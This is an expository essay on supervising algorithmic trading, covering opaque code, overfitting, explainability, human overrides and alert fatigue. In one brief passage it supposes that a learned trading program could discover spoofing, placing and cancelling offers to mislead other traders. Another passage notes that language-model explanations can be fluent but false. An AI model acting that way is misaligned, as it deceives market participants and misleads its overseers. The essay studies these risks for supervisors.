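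Large investors show only part of an order at a time and randomise their trading. HFT firms build programs to detect the hidden part. When one of their orders succeeds, it can trigger others on different exchanges, and rival programs respond to those. A supervisor could know every line of his own program and still be unable to predict the outcome, because it also depends on other firms' code. Lange and colleagues make this point when they write that the "black box" of algorithmic trading, a system whose inner workings outsiders cannot see, is really many boxes.

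People who work closely together can be ignorant too. Souleles watched a team of seven options traders for nine to ten hours a day and found them estranged from their market, even though they discussed prices openly. *Whoosh Goes the Market* follows a team that had mostly come from the pits and worked with systems prone to glitches.

In a *New Algo-Finance* article from Copenhagen Business School, Daniel Souleles classifies the things that computerised stock traders say they don't know. He looks for explanations in the history and culture of a particular group of traders, whereas economists and psychologists often explain ignorance in markets by biases common to all human minds. His approach fits Lange's firms well, because their traders' ignorance came partly from screen filters and code passes.

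Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2018), in *On studying algorithms ethnographically*, call financial algorithms "objects of ignorance" for both their users and researchers. The phrase is apt, but it covers both secrecy and complexity, which need different remedies. Figures on how well firms understand their software can also blur the two. In a 2024 Bank of England survey cited by Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026), in *The end of theory?*, only 34% of financial firms said they completely understood the artificial intelligence they used. Some of the others may have had models too complex for anyone to follow, and some may have bought software whose makers would not explain it.

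Opening the code would solve part of the problem of the vanishing offers. The supervisor would learn that his program counts offers lasting five milliseconds, and a developer could make it wait ten milliseconds before counting any offer, but the program would then react more slowly to genuine sellers. If the other firm started leaving its offers up for 20 milliseconds, the quotes would dip again, and the supervisor would still not know whether the cause was a bug, an attack or a spoofer.

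## Do traders want models they can explain?

If the program that lost money to vanishing offers had learned its rules from data, reading its code might not have helped the supervisor. No line would make the program count an offer that lasts five milliseconds. Its response would depend on thousands of numbers adjusted to fit past trading, and no developer could trace the loss to any one of them.

A firm with such a program has to decide whether testing a model and limiting what it can do is enough to justify trading on it when nobody there can explain it.

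### Written rules and learned rules

*Stock markets are facing a major challenge* (Borch, 2022) describes older trading algorithms as sets of "if… then" instructions that people design from end to end. Since the mid-2010s, more firms have added or switched to machine-learning systems. People still choose the type of model and clean the data, but the system determines what to buy and sell, when and how much.

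For the invented market maker, a person might write the rule: "If share-index futures rise by 2 cents, raise both quotes by 1 cent." Anyone who reads this rule can see that it will go wrong if the futures price arrives late. A learning system would start with arbitrary weights, compare its forecasts with the prices that followed, and adjust the weights to reduce the errors. If it has only one weight, the result may be as easy to read as the written rule. A deep neural network passes data through many layers of simple calculations, each with its own weights, so the effect of one weight depends on many others.

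Borch (2022), in *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems in automated trading*, used 213 interviews to compare systems that follow rules written by people with systems that learn their own. He found that with some learned systems, firms lack insight into how and why the system produces its trading rules. The risks also change, particularly when market conditions shift dramatically. One likely reason is that a trader who wrote a rule can remember what sort of market he wrote it for and switch it off when that market disappears, but nobody has such a memory of a learned rule.

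### Ten right out of ten

A learned rule can also fit past prices by chance. Suppose a system tests 1,024 unrelated rules for predicting whether a share will rise or fall the next day, and none of them is better than tossing a coin. Over ten past days, each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right every time, so on average one of them will have a perfect record. If a correct prediction earns $1,000 and a wrong one loses $1,000, that rule appears to have made $10,000. Over the next ten days, it will on average be right five times and make nothing.

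A model has overfitted when it has treated chance patterns in past data as information. Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, explain that the usual check is to test the model on data it did not learn from. A model that does brilliantly on the data it learned from and badly on the new data is probably overfitted. Of the 45 people they interviewed who worked with machine learning, 12 brought up the problem.

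The check gets weaker each time a quant repeats it. If he discards every rule that fails on the ten new days and keeps trying new batches of 1,024, he will need about 1,024 batches, on average, to find a worthless rule that is right on all 20 days, and a fast computer can easily test that many.

He could protect himself by testing only rules that make sense to him. With 16 such rules, the chance that any would get ten out of ten by luck is less than 2%. But he would miss any real pattern that nobody had thought of. Investment firms disagree about this choice, according to *A fool's gold (or data) mine*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. Some test only ideas backed by human intuition, while others worry that strict standards would make them miss what machine learning could find. The article adds that as many as half of the "factors" researchers have found (characteristics supposed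 to predict returns) are now in doubt.

Financial data make overfitting especially likely. A senior director at a large British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that markets are unlike facial recognition because there is a lot of "spurious stuff" behind the data, and it changes very quickly. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees said that finance often has only a few hundred relevant observations to learn from.

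### Ockham's razor

For *The virtue of simplicity*, Hansen (2020) interviewed quants who apply machine learning to trading and other financial problems. They were fond of Ockham's razor, which in model building means leaving out an input or layer unless there is a good reason to include it.

The quants thought simplicity gave them control over how a model developed. They could better foresee what a change would do, explain the finished model to other people and answer for its results. When they said they had a "feel" for a model, they meant that they understood its basic logic and could interpret its output. They did not expect to account for every detail. A quant with a feel for the invented market maker would know that its quotes follow the futures price, even if he couldn't calculate the next quote himself.

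Hansen at first took this preoccupation for "blind reliance" on a contested principle but came to see it as a sign of how much human judgement still matters in finance, according to *Humans are Not Obsolete*, an article from CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts.

Quants also have practical reasons to stop refining a model. At a conference in London in 2018, Hansen heard a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank present a model that was ready for use. When someone asked why his team had run so few tests, he said, "Because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

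The control Hansen describes belongs mainly to the people who build the model, and the quants he studied had a professional interest in saying they understood their own work.

### The best model they never traded

Hansen and Borch found the same preference among the people who decide whether to use a model. They drew on 182 interviews conducted between late 2017 and late 2020, including the 45 with people who used machine learning. A quant at a large British hedge fund told them about a model that had done well in ten years of backtests, which are trials on past data. He said it was "the best we had ever done," but senior management refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from.

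Hansen and Borch cite press reports that two other firms, the investment managers Man Group and BlackRock, shelved models they found too opaque. A quant at an American hedge fund said that traders and portfolio managers would "never put money on something they do not understand", and that many of them had forgotten the mathematics or physics they had studied. He therefore expected linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to remain in use for ever. He shared their caution, because someone who doesn't understand a model can't tell how it will behave under stress.

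No one can know whether the British managers were right, because the model never traded. A ten-year record is much better evidence than a ten-day one, but its value depends on how many other models the team had tried first. If this model was the best of thousands, some of its success was probably luck, but if it was one of three, the managers may have given up a lot of money.

Some firms also have to explain their decisions to other people. A former portfolio manager told Hansen and Borch that asset managers in particular need to understand how a model got its answer. He also thought a model should be complex enough to be hard to copy, which conflicts with the quants' preference for simple models. High-frequency trading firms have no clients to satisfy, so only the concern about copying applies to them.

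This reluctance has not stopped firms from using machine learning. Even in Hansen and Borch's interviews, a few firms were entirely committed to complex machine-learning models. In his 2026 book *Trading Beyond Understanding*, Borch calls these systems "trading automatons", meaning semi-independent systems that learn from markets and act on their own. The book draws on more than a decade of fieldwork, including the years when many traders said they would not use a model they couldn't explain.

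It is harder to say how common the automatons are. In his 2022 article, Borch wrote that machine-learning algorithms already dominated financial markets, but he gave no figure. He cited estimates that algorithms send 99% of orders in some markets, though those estimates also count programs that follow written rules.

### One uncertainty for another

Hansen and Borch's most detailed case is a clearing division at a large European bank, which settles clients' trades and lends them money to hold their positions. Each day it calculates how much collateral clients must leave with the bank to cover possible losses. Its standard models estimated how much a client's portfolio could lose by the next day in normal conditions, but they could not detect whether a client's trading algorithm had gone wrong.

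The local exchange alone handled about four million transactions a day, far too many for anyone to read. The risk team therefore built a neural network to look for trades that differed from the rest of the data. The head of the team gave the example of a client that normally made one trade a second and suddenly made ten thousand. In such a case, he would ring the client and ask whether something was wrong.

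Hansen and Borch say that such a model absorbs uncertainty about a bank's clients, because it turns millions of confusing transactions into a warning that somebody can act on. But the model also creates what they call "critical model uncertainty", because people can't explain how it produced the warning.

The bank can tolerate this uncertainty because the model only prompts a phone call to the client, who can explain the strange trades. A false alarm wastes a few minutes. A fault that the model misses is more dangerous, because nobody will call about it. If a similar network bought and sold shares, a mistake would cost money immediately and there would be no client to ask, so an explanation matters more when a program acts on its own forecasts.

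Hansen and Borch also suggest that power inside firms may shift towards machines. They build on an older idea from organisation theory, that whoever turns evidence into a conclusion gains power over those who see only the conclusion. Their interviews suggest a limit to this, since the senior managers at the British hedge fund could not follow the model but could still refuse to use it.

### Getting to know a neural network

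Some firms use a deep neural network and try to explain it afterwards. *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) examines one trading firm's attempts to explain the predictions its network traded on. In *Comprehending machine learning explainability*, a summary for a data company, Tung says that the firm does high-frequency trading and that the researchers studied it over time.

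Borch and Min found that the attempts had both anthropomorphic elements, which treat a machine like a person, and technomorphic ones, which treat a person like a machine. A trader thinks anthropomorphically if he says a program has become nervous. He thinks technomorphically if he ignores the news and asks what he would predict from only the numbers the program receives. This could be useful because it would remind him that the program's data doesn't include a takeover rumour he has just read.

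They compare the relationship to companionship between people and other species. A dog's owner can often predict what it will do without knowing how its brain works. If traders understand a neural network in this way, their explanations come from familiarity with it rather than knowledge of how it works. But familiarity depends on past situations, and a supervisor most needs to predict what the program will do in a new one.

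A risk manager at Man AHL, a part of Man Group that trades by computer, makes a similar comparison in *Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief*, saying that overseeing learning algorithms resembles monitoring human portfolio managers. The comparison is reasonable, because firms have long given money to people who could not explain how they traded, including one of the futures traders in Zaloom's study.

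Getting to know a human trader has its limits too. Nick Leeson's unauthorised trading in Singapore brought down Barings, a British bank, in 1995. Borch uses the case to explain the "principal-agent problem", in which someone acting on another's behalf puts his own interests first. A firm can try to prevent this with contracts and bonuses, but these have no effect on a program.

A learned program may find a profitable strategy that is unethical or illegal, even though it has no interests of its own. The invented market maker could learn that placing offers and then cancelling them makes a share cheaper to buy. Nobody would have told it to mislead other traders, and its profits would look like a success. To catch this, a supervisor would have to examine how the program made its money as well as the amount.

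### Does complexity pay?

Traders would lose little by insisting on simple models if those models forecast as well as complex ones. Petter Kolm, a professor at New York University, and Nicholas Westray, who works on high-frequency trading at an investment firm, won a Risk.net award for research that partly tests whether simple models do. According to *Buy-side quants of the year*, they used order-book data for 115 stocks to compare how accurately four types of neural network predicted returns.

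The most elaborate networks did not help much. Including the time of each change to the order book probably mattered much more. The quants also got better results by preparing the data themselves than by having a sophisticated model learn to do it. The models did worse when given a longer history, such as the last 1,000 changes to the order book instead of the last 500.

Kolm and Westray think this is partly because traders cancel and replace many orders around a price change, which destroys patterns the model has learned. Westray also points to the shortage of useful data. Ten thousand pictures of cats look fairly similar, he says, but the order book can look very different before each of ten thousand price rises.

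These results support the quants' belief that complexity often adds little, but they don't show that a model traders can explain would perform as well as a complex one. The simplest model in the test was a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that traders who can't understand deep networks probably wouldn't understand either.

A supervisor may find it more useful to know that the forecasts were better for stocks with busy order books and steady buying and selling. Kolm and Westray advise firms to watch these conditions to judge how reliable a forecast is. A trader could do this without knowing why the model made any particular prediction, and could reduce the position limit if prices started jumping about.

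Other researchers, Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou, defend complex models in their 2023 paper *The Virtue of Complexity in Machine Learning Portfolios*, which the newsletter harbourfrontquant summarises in *Simplicity or Complexity?*. They argue that a model can make large profits even if its forecasts look poor by a standard measure of accuracy. Suppose a model predicts every day that a share will rise by 10 cents, and each day it rises by 1 cent. The model is wrong by 9 cents a day, while a forecast of no change would be wrong by only 1 cent, but a trader who bought the share because of the model's forecasts would still make money.

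Both sets of results can be right, because Kolm and Westray measured the accuracy of very short-term forecasts, while Kelly and his colleagues studied the profits of investment portfolios. A firm that always rejects complex models may therefore lose more in one kind of trading than in another.

### Tests, limits and profits

Tests and limits have the advantage that they can work whatever the cause of a mistake. If the invented market maker may hold no more than 1,000 shares, a one-dollar fall in the price costs it at most $1,000 on that holding, whether or not a person wrote the rule that made it buy.

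But somebody has to foresee what the limit should prevent. Suppose the program starts buying 1,000 shares at $100.02 and immediately selling them at $99.98. It loses $40 each time, or $4,000 after 100 rounds, without ever breaking the position limit. A separate limit on losses would stop it, but only if someone had thought to set one. Borch similarly says that what he calls a "straight jacket" of controls is important, but that it is difficult to define the right controls if nobody can work out why the system trades as it does.

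Profits are even less reassuring, because they were made in conditions that have already occurred. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech, Hall described a 2014 finding that a change too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. In one well-known example, the network mistook a panda for a gibbon. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise turn a "buy" signal into a "strong sell", either by chance or because somebody intended it.

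Hall raised this as a question rather than reporting a case from the markets. A supervisor would find the danger hard to spot, because anyone can see that an altered picture still shows a panda, but no trader can tell at a glance that an altered set of prices should still mean "buy". Part of Hall's solution is to find such examples and train the model on them, a form of testing that can work even if nobody can explain the model.

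Regulators want managers to understand their models but don't specify how well. Svetlova and Arnoldi quote Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, who said in 2024 that managers must "understand and manage what their AI models are doing". In the Bank's survey that year, about 75% of financial firms used artificial intelligence, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used.

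Supervisors should have at least the general understanding of trading algorithms that the rules already require of compliance staff. Good limits can contain many of a program's mistakes, but a supervisor can't judge whether the limits suit the current market unless he knows what data the program uses and in which conditions it has been reliable. Demanding a reason for every trade would rule out some useful models, and the reasons given might be wrong.

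### Would an explanation change what a supervisor does?

Explanations matter before a model starts trading. The British hedge fund rejected its best model because the model lacked an explanation. There is much less evidence that an explanation changes what the supervisor does once a program is running.

Several people told Svetlova and Arnoldi that they had made their models explainable by using software that estimates which inputs contributed most to a prediction. The researchers are sceptical, because these tools find correlations rather than causes. One interviewee described a loan-default model that gave "length of employment" as a reason for rejecting an applicant, without indicating whether the person had been in the job too long or not long enough.

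A trading supervisor could have the same trouble. If the software explains the invented market maker's sale of shares as "order book activity", he learns almost nothing. An explanation that a fall in futures prices caused the sale is more useful, because he can check whether those prices are up to date and stop the program if they aren't.

People can also invent explanations. One interviewee said that after a data-driven analysis, "people can take whatever economic intuition story they want from the results". Another had seen financial professionals make up reasons for correlations that nobody understood. A trader who hears such a story may trust the model more without learning anything about it.

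Language models could make this problem worse, because their explanations of a model's decisions can be fluent but false, and the supervisor would need some other way to check them. CFA Institute's *Deep Learning* presents language models as a way to make models' decisions easier to explain. Hansen and Borch finished their fieldwork in 2020, before language models were in wide use, so their interviews can't show how traders respond to such explanations or how they would supervise agents built on language models.

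Supervisors also intervene for other reasons. Svetlova and Arnoldi found that finance professionals sometimes override a model because their own experience makes them doubt its output, or because regulators require them to step in. A trader who knows that a company's chief executive is about to leave can see that a model's forecast is missing something, even without an explanation of the model.

A developer of trading software told Svetlova and Arnoldi, somewhat sarcastically, that if artificial intelligence products complied with the rules, many traders would use this as an excuse to rely heavily on them. An explanation written to satisfy a compliance department could also make people less careful.

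Neither Svetlova and Arnoldi nor Hansen and Borch compared supervisors who had explanations with supervisors who did not. A firm could do so by replaying the same trading day to two groups, with late price data in some hours and a real market fall in others. If the group with explanations more often stopped the program when the data were late and left it running when the market fell, the explanations would be helping. If that group stopped the program less often in both situations, the explanations might only be giving people a reason to leave it alone.

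## Why are traders trained not to interfere with their algorithms?

A supervisor whose program has lost money for three days may want to switch it off, whether or not he can explain the losses. Many people in high-frequency trading (HFT) think he should resist, because they believe a tested program forecasts better than a frightened person. Ernie Chan, a former IBM researcher who later ran a quantitative trading firm, has found it "seldom a good idea to manually override a model", however treacherous the market looks. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) quote his advice in *Humans in charge of trading robots*, then test a similar claim.

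### The ideal trader

*High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* (Borch and Lange, 2017) examines what the advice not to interfere demands of traders. Borch and Lange interviewed high-frequency traders, observed them at work and read "how to" books on high-frequency trading (HFT). Supporters of HFT often justify it by saying that algorithms are more rational than people and less prone to emotional decisions. Borch and Lange point out that people are still involved, so a trader's feelings can affect the market through what he does to the program.

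Borch and Lange describe an ideal trader who keeps his emotions out of the algorithm. They use the term "self-techniques" for the practices by which traders discipline themselves and curb their emotional attachment. Firms do some of the training too, as the technology chief did with his surprise shutdowns. A trader can also decide when to intervene before he is under pressure, for instance by writing down how large a loss would make him stop the program.

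This field study draws on both observations and how-to books, which describe how their authors think readers should behave. A trader who says in an interview that he never interferes may also be describing the ideal rather than his own conduct. The study is good evidence that traders see emotional interference as a weakness, but it can't show whether leaving the program alone makes more money.

Borch has also questioned the idea that machines stay calm. In the magazine Limn, he writes that many algorithms that normally offered to buy and sell left the market quickly during the Flash Crash of 2010. A former algorithmic trader remembered seeing no bids or offers for major shares for probably 30 seconds to a minute. Someone had presumably written the rules that made the programs withdraw, so a trader who leaves his program alone may be relying on another person's caution instead of his own.

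### Three losing days

A sound strategy can lose often. Peter Brown, co-head of the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, once described a signal based on the weather, in which the French market was more likely to rise when Paris was sunny than when it was cloudy. According to Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box*, this held only slightly more than half the time. Renaissance looked for many such weak signals, since other traders would already have used up any strong ones.

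Suppose a program makes $10,000 on 55% of days and loses $10,000 on the other 45%, and each day's result is independent of the others. It earns $1,000 a day on average, or $250,000 over a year of 250 trading days. Three losing days in a row will occur by chance after about 18 days of trading, on average. If a nervous trader switches the program off for ten days each time this happens, it runs for less than two-thirds of the year and makes about $160,000. The days he skips would have been as profitable, on average, as the days he trades.

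Stopping an algorithm costs even more if rebounds tend to follow losses. A program that buys shares after they have fallen too far may lose money until the shares recover, so a trader who sells its holdings before then takes the loss and misses the recovery.

But the trader can't be certain that the program still works. Say he initially sees a 10% chance that it has broken down and now wins on only 45% of days. A broken program has a 55% chance of losing each day, against 45% for a working one, so each losing day multiplies the odds of a breakdown by 55/45, or about 1.22. After three losing days in a row, the chance of a breakdown is still only 17%. Losing days would have to outnumber winning days by 11 before a breakdown became more likely than not, and by then the program would have lost $110,000.

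The evidence builds up faster if the program trades more often. A program that makes 1,000 separate trades a day and wins 55% of them, with wins and losses of equal size, should lose money on fewer than one day in 1,000. Three losing days in a row would almost certainly mean that something was wrong, unless the trades tended to fail together. The usual argument for leaving a program alone during a losing streak is therefore weaker for many HFT programs than for a slower fund, at least when the streak lasts for days.

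### Hope and revenge

Traders who dealt by hand had a different rule, which was to cut their losses. If a futures contract fell after a pit trader bought it, he was supposed to sell quickly instead of hoping that the price would recover. He was also not supposed to make a bigger trade to win the money back. Zaloom's veteran was talking about this discipline when he said a trader had to "love to lose money".

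An algorithm supervisor needs the same calm, but often needs it to keep from intervening. One reason is that the program may already be reducing its risk, as the invented market maker does when it lowers its quotes. A supervisor who also sells by hand could leave the program with fewer shares than it was designed to hold, or with none when buyers arrive.

Hope and revenge can still affect how a trader supervises his program. Doubling its position limit to win back yesterday's losses is much like making a bigger trade in the pit. The rule against interfering should therefore apply to raising the risk as well as reducing it, including after a good week, when a trader may feel that his program can't lose.

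### Married to a program

Emotional attachment can also keep a trader from stopping a program when he should. If he spent a year building it, he may blame a run of losses on bad luck when a colleague would see that the strategy no longer works. A trader can become as "married" to a program as pit traders were to losing positions, and the attachment may last longer because he can close each losing trade and still believe in the strategy behind it.

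In the example, waiting 50 days to stop the broken program costs $50,000 on average, as does stopping a sound program for 50 days. A firm that warns its traders only about panic guards against stopping sound programs but may encourage traders to keep broken ones running, since a trader who can't bear to give up his program can say he is following the rule.

Observers find it hard to tell patience from denial. Asking the trader what would change his mind is a better check. If he set a loss limit before the losing streak began and raises it when the program reaches it, attachment to the program is a likely explanation. A colleague who didn't build the program could also review it, though he may not know enough to do so if the firm keeps its code in separate pieces.

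Some interventions have little to do with either feeling. A trader may stop a program because of a fault, such as late price data, and Seyfert's traders stepped in when they thought a program was out of step with the market. At Renaissance, according to Bloomberg, staff checked that actual trades and profits matched the intended ones, because a bad price could disrupt the whole operation. Such a check can reveal a fault even on a profitable day.

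### When an algorithm makes a mistake

Experiments on forecasting help explain why people might need training to leave a program alone. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing them make the same mistake. In the paper's five studies, participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether to tie their rewards to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

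A supervisor sees his program make mistakes every day, so he may be especially prone to this reaction. But the experiments weren't about trading. The researchers knew the algorithm was the better forecaster, so they could say that rejecting it was a mistake. A trader doesn't know that about his program, and a string of bad forecasts may be the first sign that the market has changed.

People don't always distrust algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, even without knowing how the algorithm worked. The two sets of results are compatible if people start by trusting an algorithm and turn against it when they see it fail. A new supervisor could then be too slow to stop a program at first, and too quick after his first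 bad week.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A trader who can choose a half-spread of 2 or 3 cents might likewise be less tempted to switch the program off. If so, a firm could have a good reason to offer him a setting that makes little difference to its profits. He would feel more in control, but that feeling should not be mistaken for discretion.

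### Do overrides make money?

The experiment by Asparouhova and colleagues comes closer to trading. Students at two Australian universities traded an asset in a type of laboratory market that often produces bubbles, in which the price departs from what the asset will pay out. In 13 sessions they could trade both by hand and with simple robots, and in four only by hand. Some of those with robots could stop or replace them at any time. Others could not stop a robot once it had started, and some of these also faced a penalty if they took too long to start one.

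Bubbles were as large and as frequent in the sessions with robots as in those without. The researchers had expected robots to reduce bubbles because students would have to think ahead when choosing one, and to help most when students couldn't stop them, since a bad choice would then cost more. Students who used robots did not earn more on average, but those who also traded by hand did.

This counts against the idea that traders do best by leaving everything to a program. It is weaker evidence that they benefit from overriding one, because a student who trades by hand alongside a robot may leave the robot running. Better traders may also have been more likely to combine the two.

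Some investment managers say that human judgement improves their returns. Northern Trust credited its portfolio managers' decisions with a third of the excess returns of one of its US share strategies, according to Institutional Investor's *Did the Model Do Anything Stupid*. Northern Trust's head of quantitative research gave the example of the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, which a person could react to well before they showed up in historical financial data. At the asset manager Robeco, analysts did a final check of a credit model's proposed purchases for risks it didn't measure, such as fraud or lawsuits, without repeating its work.

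These are journalists' reports of what firms say about themselves, and the firms have a reason to tell clients that their staff are worth paying for. The funds also trade slowly enough for someone to examine a purchase before making it. Robeco's division of labour is still sensible, because it lets an analyst overrule the model when he has information the model lacks, but not when he merely dislikes the result.

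A comparison of whole funds seems to give more support for leaving decisions to the model. In *Man vs. Machine*, Harvey, Rattray and colleagues compared hedge funds that follow systematic rules with funds whose managers use their own judgement. According to CXO Advisory's summary, the systematic funds did substantially better than the others in "macro" investing, which bets on broad economic trends, and about equally well in shares. Two of the researchers worked for Man Group, which runs systematic funds. More importantly, the study compares different funds, so it can't show whether a systematic fund gains or loses when somebody overrides its model.

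To find out whether traders' overrides help, a firm would have to record each one and work out what the program would have earned without it. This is easiest for a small position, because the program's own trades would hardly have moved the price. In high-frequency trading, other programs might have responded to the orders the trader prevented, so the firm could only estimate the result.

### August 2007

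The best-known override happened at Renaissance, whose success was the strongest argument for trusting a model. In August 2007, several large hedge funds that traded by computer suffered sudden losses. Renaissance's main fund, Medallion, lost almost $1 billion, around a fifth of its value, within days. Bloomberg reported on 10 August that a second fund, for outside investors, had fallen 8.7% that month.

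Jim Simons, the firm's founder, told investors, "The culprit is not our Basic System", according to *Hedge Funds Are Beginning to Disclose Recent Losses*, a blog post from the time. He blamed other funds for selling similar shares to reduce their borrowing.

Market data broadly support him. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple market-making strategy and found that it lost money in the week of 6 August but made money before and after. They attribute the episode to funds selling off their portfolios throughout July and early August, combined with a temporary withdrawal of market makers' money from 8 August. A fund that kept its positions could therefore have recovered if it had enough money to wait, but the simulated strategy had no lenders who might demand repayment midweek.

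Journalists disagree about what Renaissance did. Bloomberg's 2016 account says that executives were on the verge of selling when the market rebounded, and that they learned "Don't mess with the models." Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book on Simons says that Simons did sell. In the passages quoted by Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019), Simons was scared, did not know whether the firm could survive much more, and cut its share positions until the market settled. Some staff later complained that profits would have been larger if he had not overridden the system, and he replied that he would do the same again.

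Zuckerman's version seems more likely to be right, because it includes the staff's complaint and Simons's answer. Renaissance's executives declined to comment for the Bloomberg article. In both accounts the funds recovered, and Medallion ended the year up 85.9%.

CFA Institute's review of Zuckerman's book calls the sales panicked and treats them as a case of algorithm aversion. That may be unfair to Simons, who had to decide before the market rebounded, while the staff who complained knew it had. If, for example, keeping every position had given Medallion a 90% chance of winning back the $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing the remaining $4 billion, holding on would have gained $500 million on average. An owner could still reasonably refuse, because a fund that loses everything can't make the money back later. Simons may still have sold too much out of fear, but neither account gives enough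 detail to judge.

Unlike most supervisors, Simons also had the authority to override the system despite his colleagues' doubts, and he could not lose his job over the complaints that followed.

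## Can a trader stay attentive while an algorithm trades?

A supervisor who follows the advice not to interfere may have nothing to do for hours, but he still has to notice the few moments when he should step in. People are bad at this kind of watching. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small, regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more of the longer jumps after the first half-hour than at the start. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

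Lisanne Bainbridge applied the finding to automation in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, including watching for rare failures. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job well. Nobody can watch an uneventful display closely for much more than half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to monitor the system, and somebody must then notice if the alarm breaks down. Bainbridge also doubted that making operators write down readings would keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

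Bainbridge's argument needs some adjusting for trading. A trading screen is almost never still, though hardly any of what happens on it matters. A trader who adjusts settings all morning also has more to keep him awake than one who waits for an alarm. Waiting for an alarm is closer to the work she described, especially on the night shifts when high-frequency traders fairly often fell asleep.

### Half a second too slow

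Some media theorists go further than Bainbridge. They start from the idea that people become aware of an event about half a second after it happens, and argue that computers can use this gap to influence people before they are aware of it. High-frequency trading is one of their main examples. A program that reacts in a millionth of a second can react 500,000 times in a row in half a second.

Beverungen and Lange (2018), in *Cognition in High-frequency Trading*, argue that traders know consciousness is slow and develop "modes of awareness" that allow for it. They draw on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. In *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms*, Hayles reserves "thought" for conscious creatures but uses "cognition" more widely, for processing information and changing behaviour in response, which a swarm of insects does but a glacier does not. A trading program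 also has cognition by this definition, so a trader can leave the fast reactions to the program and look for slower patterns himself.

The slower patterns come from adding many trades together. Suppose the invented market maker normally holds between minus 1,000 and plus 1,000 shares (a minus sign means it has sold shares it still has to buy back). If a fault makes it buy 100 shares five times a second, no single purchase looks odd, but a graph shows its holding rising by 500 shares a second and leaving the usual range within a few seconds.

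Sound can do the same job while the trader looks elsewhere, as when the head of trading left his interview with Seyfert after hearing the sound that signalled a sale. But a trader can more easily miss a program that has stopped when it should be trading, because it makes no sound. People also stop noticing sounds that go on all day, and not every firm uses sound.

Beverungen and Lange also think firms will keep needing people, because HFT algorithms have to be "stupid" to be fast and because competition limits how far firms can automate. Their argument shows that traders can adapt to a machine they cannot keep up with, but not how many faults they catch by doing so.

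### 750 incident reports

*Human factors in financial trading* (Leaver and Reader, 2016) gives some figures on inattention at a large energy trading firm. Leaver and Reader analysed 750 incidents that staff reported between January 2013 and January 2015, equal to about 1% of the firm's trades. An incident was a mistake that cost the firm money or exposed it to unwanted risk, or could have done so. Staff described each one in their own words and could stay anonymous. Leaver classified the causes of all 750, Reader separately classified half of them, and the two mostly agreed.

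Situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next, was a problem in 51% of the incidents. Attention was the problem in 56% of those cases, or 28% of all the incidents. In one example, somebody swapped a trade's price and volume when entering it.

Slips and lapses, such as typing an extra digit, were even more common and played a part in 61% of incidents. (The percentages overlap because one incident can have several causes.) When a slip was the only problem, other staff or the firm's controls usually caught it. Mistakes were more likely to get through when both situational awareness and teamwork were poor. Leaver, Griffiths and Reader's *Near misses in financial trading* later analysed 1,000 errors that a trading organisation caught in time. Teamwork helped to catch 65% of them and situational awareness 46%. A supervisor who sits behind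 a dividing wall with a filter on his screen may therefore lose some protection.

These results apply only loosely to algorithm supervisors. The energy firm made about 37,500 trades a year, or 150 each working day, and many of the reports concern people typing in trades. Leaver and Reader did not study fatigue or stress, so they can't say whether mistakes became more frequent towards the end of a shift. They also relied on people noticing mistakes and choosing to report them. A supervisor who never notices a fault can't report missing it, so a voluntary system probably undercounts the lapses that matter most in supervising algorithms.

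### Five faults in 100,000 checks

Since nobody can follow every trade, firms rely on automatic alerts. When faults are rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system runs 100,000 checks a day on the invented market maker, and five of them coincide with a real fault. If the system detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the other checks, it will flag nearly all the faults, along with about 500 checks on which nothing was wrong. Only about 1% of its roughly 505 alerts will be real.

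In an eight-hour day, the supervisor receives an alert roughly once a minute. If each takes two minutes to investigate, he has time for 240 of them. If he chooses those at random, he will find only two or three of the five faults. He could also dismiss every alert unread and be right 99% of the time. These conditions lead to alert fatigue, in which people who receive mostly false alarms stop taking them seriously.

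If the firm raises the threshold so that only a larger departure from normal triggers an alert, the system gives fewer false alarms but misses more faults. In the table, the medium threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.05% and the detection rate to 80%, and the high threshold cuts them to 0.005% and 40%. These figures are invented too.

| Threshold | False alarms a day | Faults flagged a day | Share of alerts that are real | Time to check every alert | Faults one supervisor finds a day |
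|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 4.95 | 1% | 17 hours | 2.4 |
| Medium | 50 | 4 | 7% | 1.8 hours | 4 |
| High | 5 | 2 | 29% | 14 minutes | 2 |

At the low threshold, the system misses one fault every 20 days. At the medium threshold, it misses one every day, but the supervisor finds more faults than at the low threshold because he has time to check all the alerts. At the high threshold, he gets few alerts, but the system misses three of the five faults.

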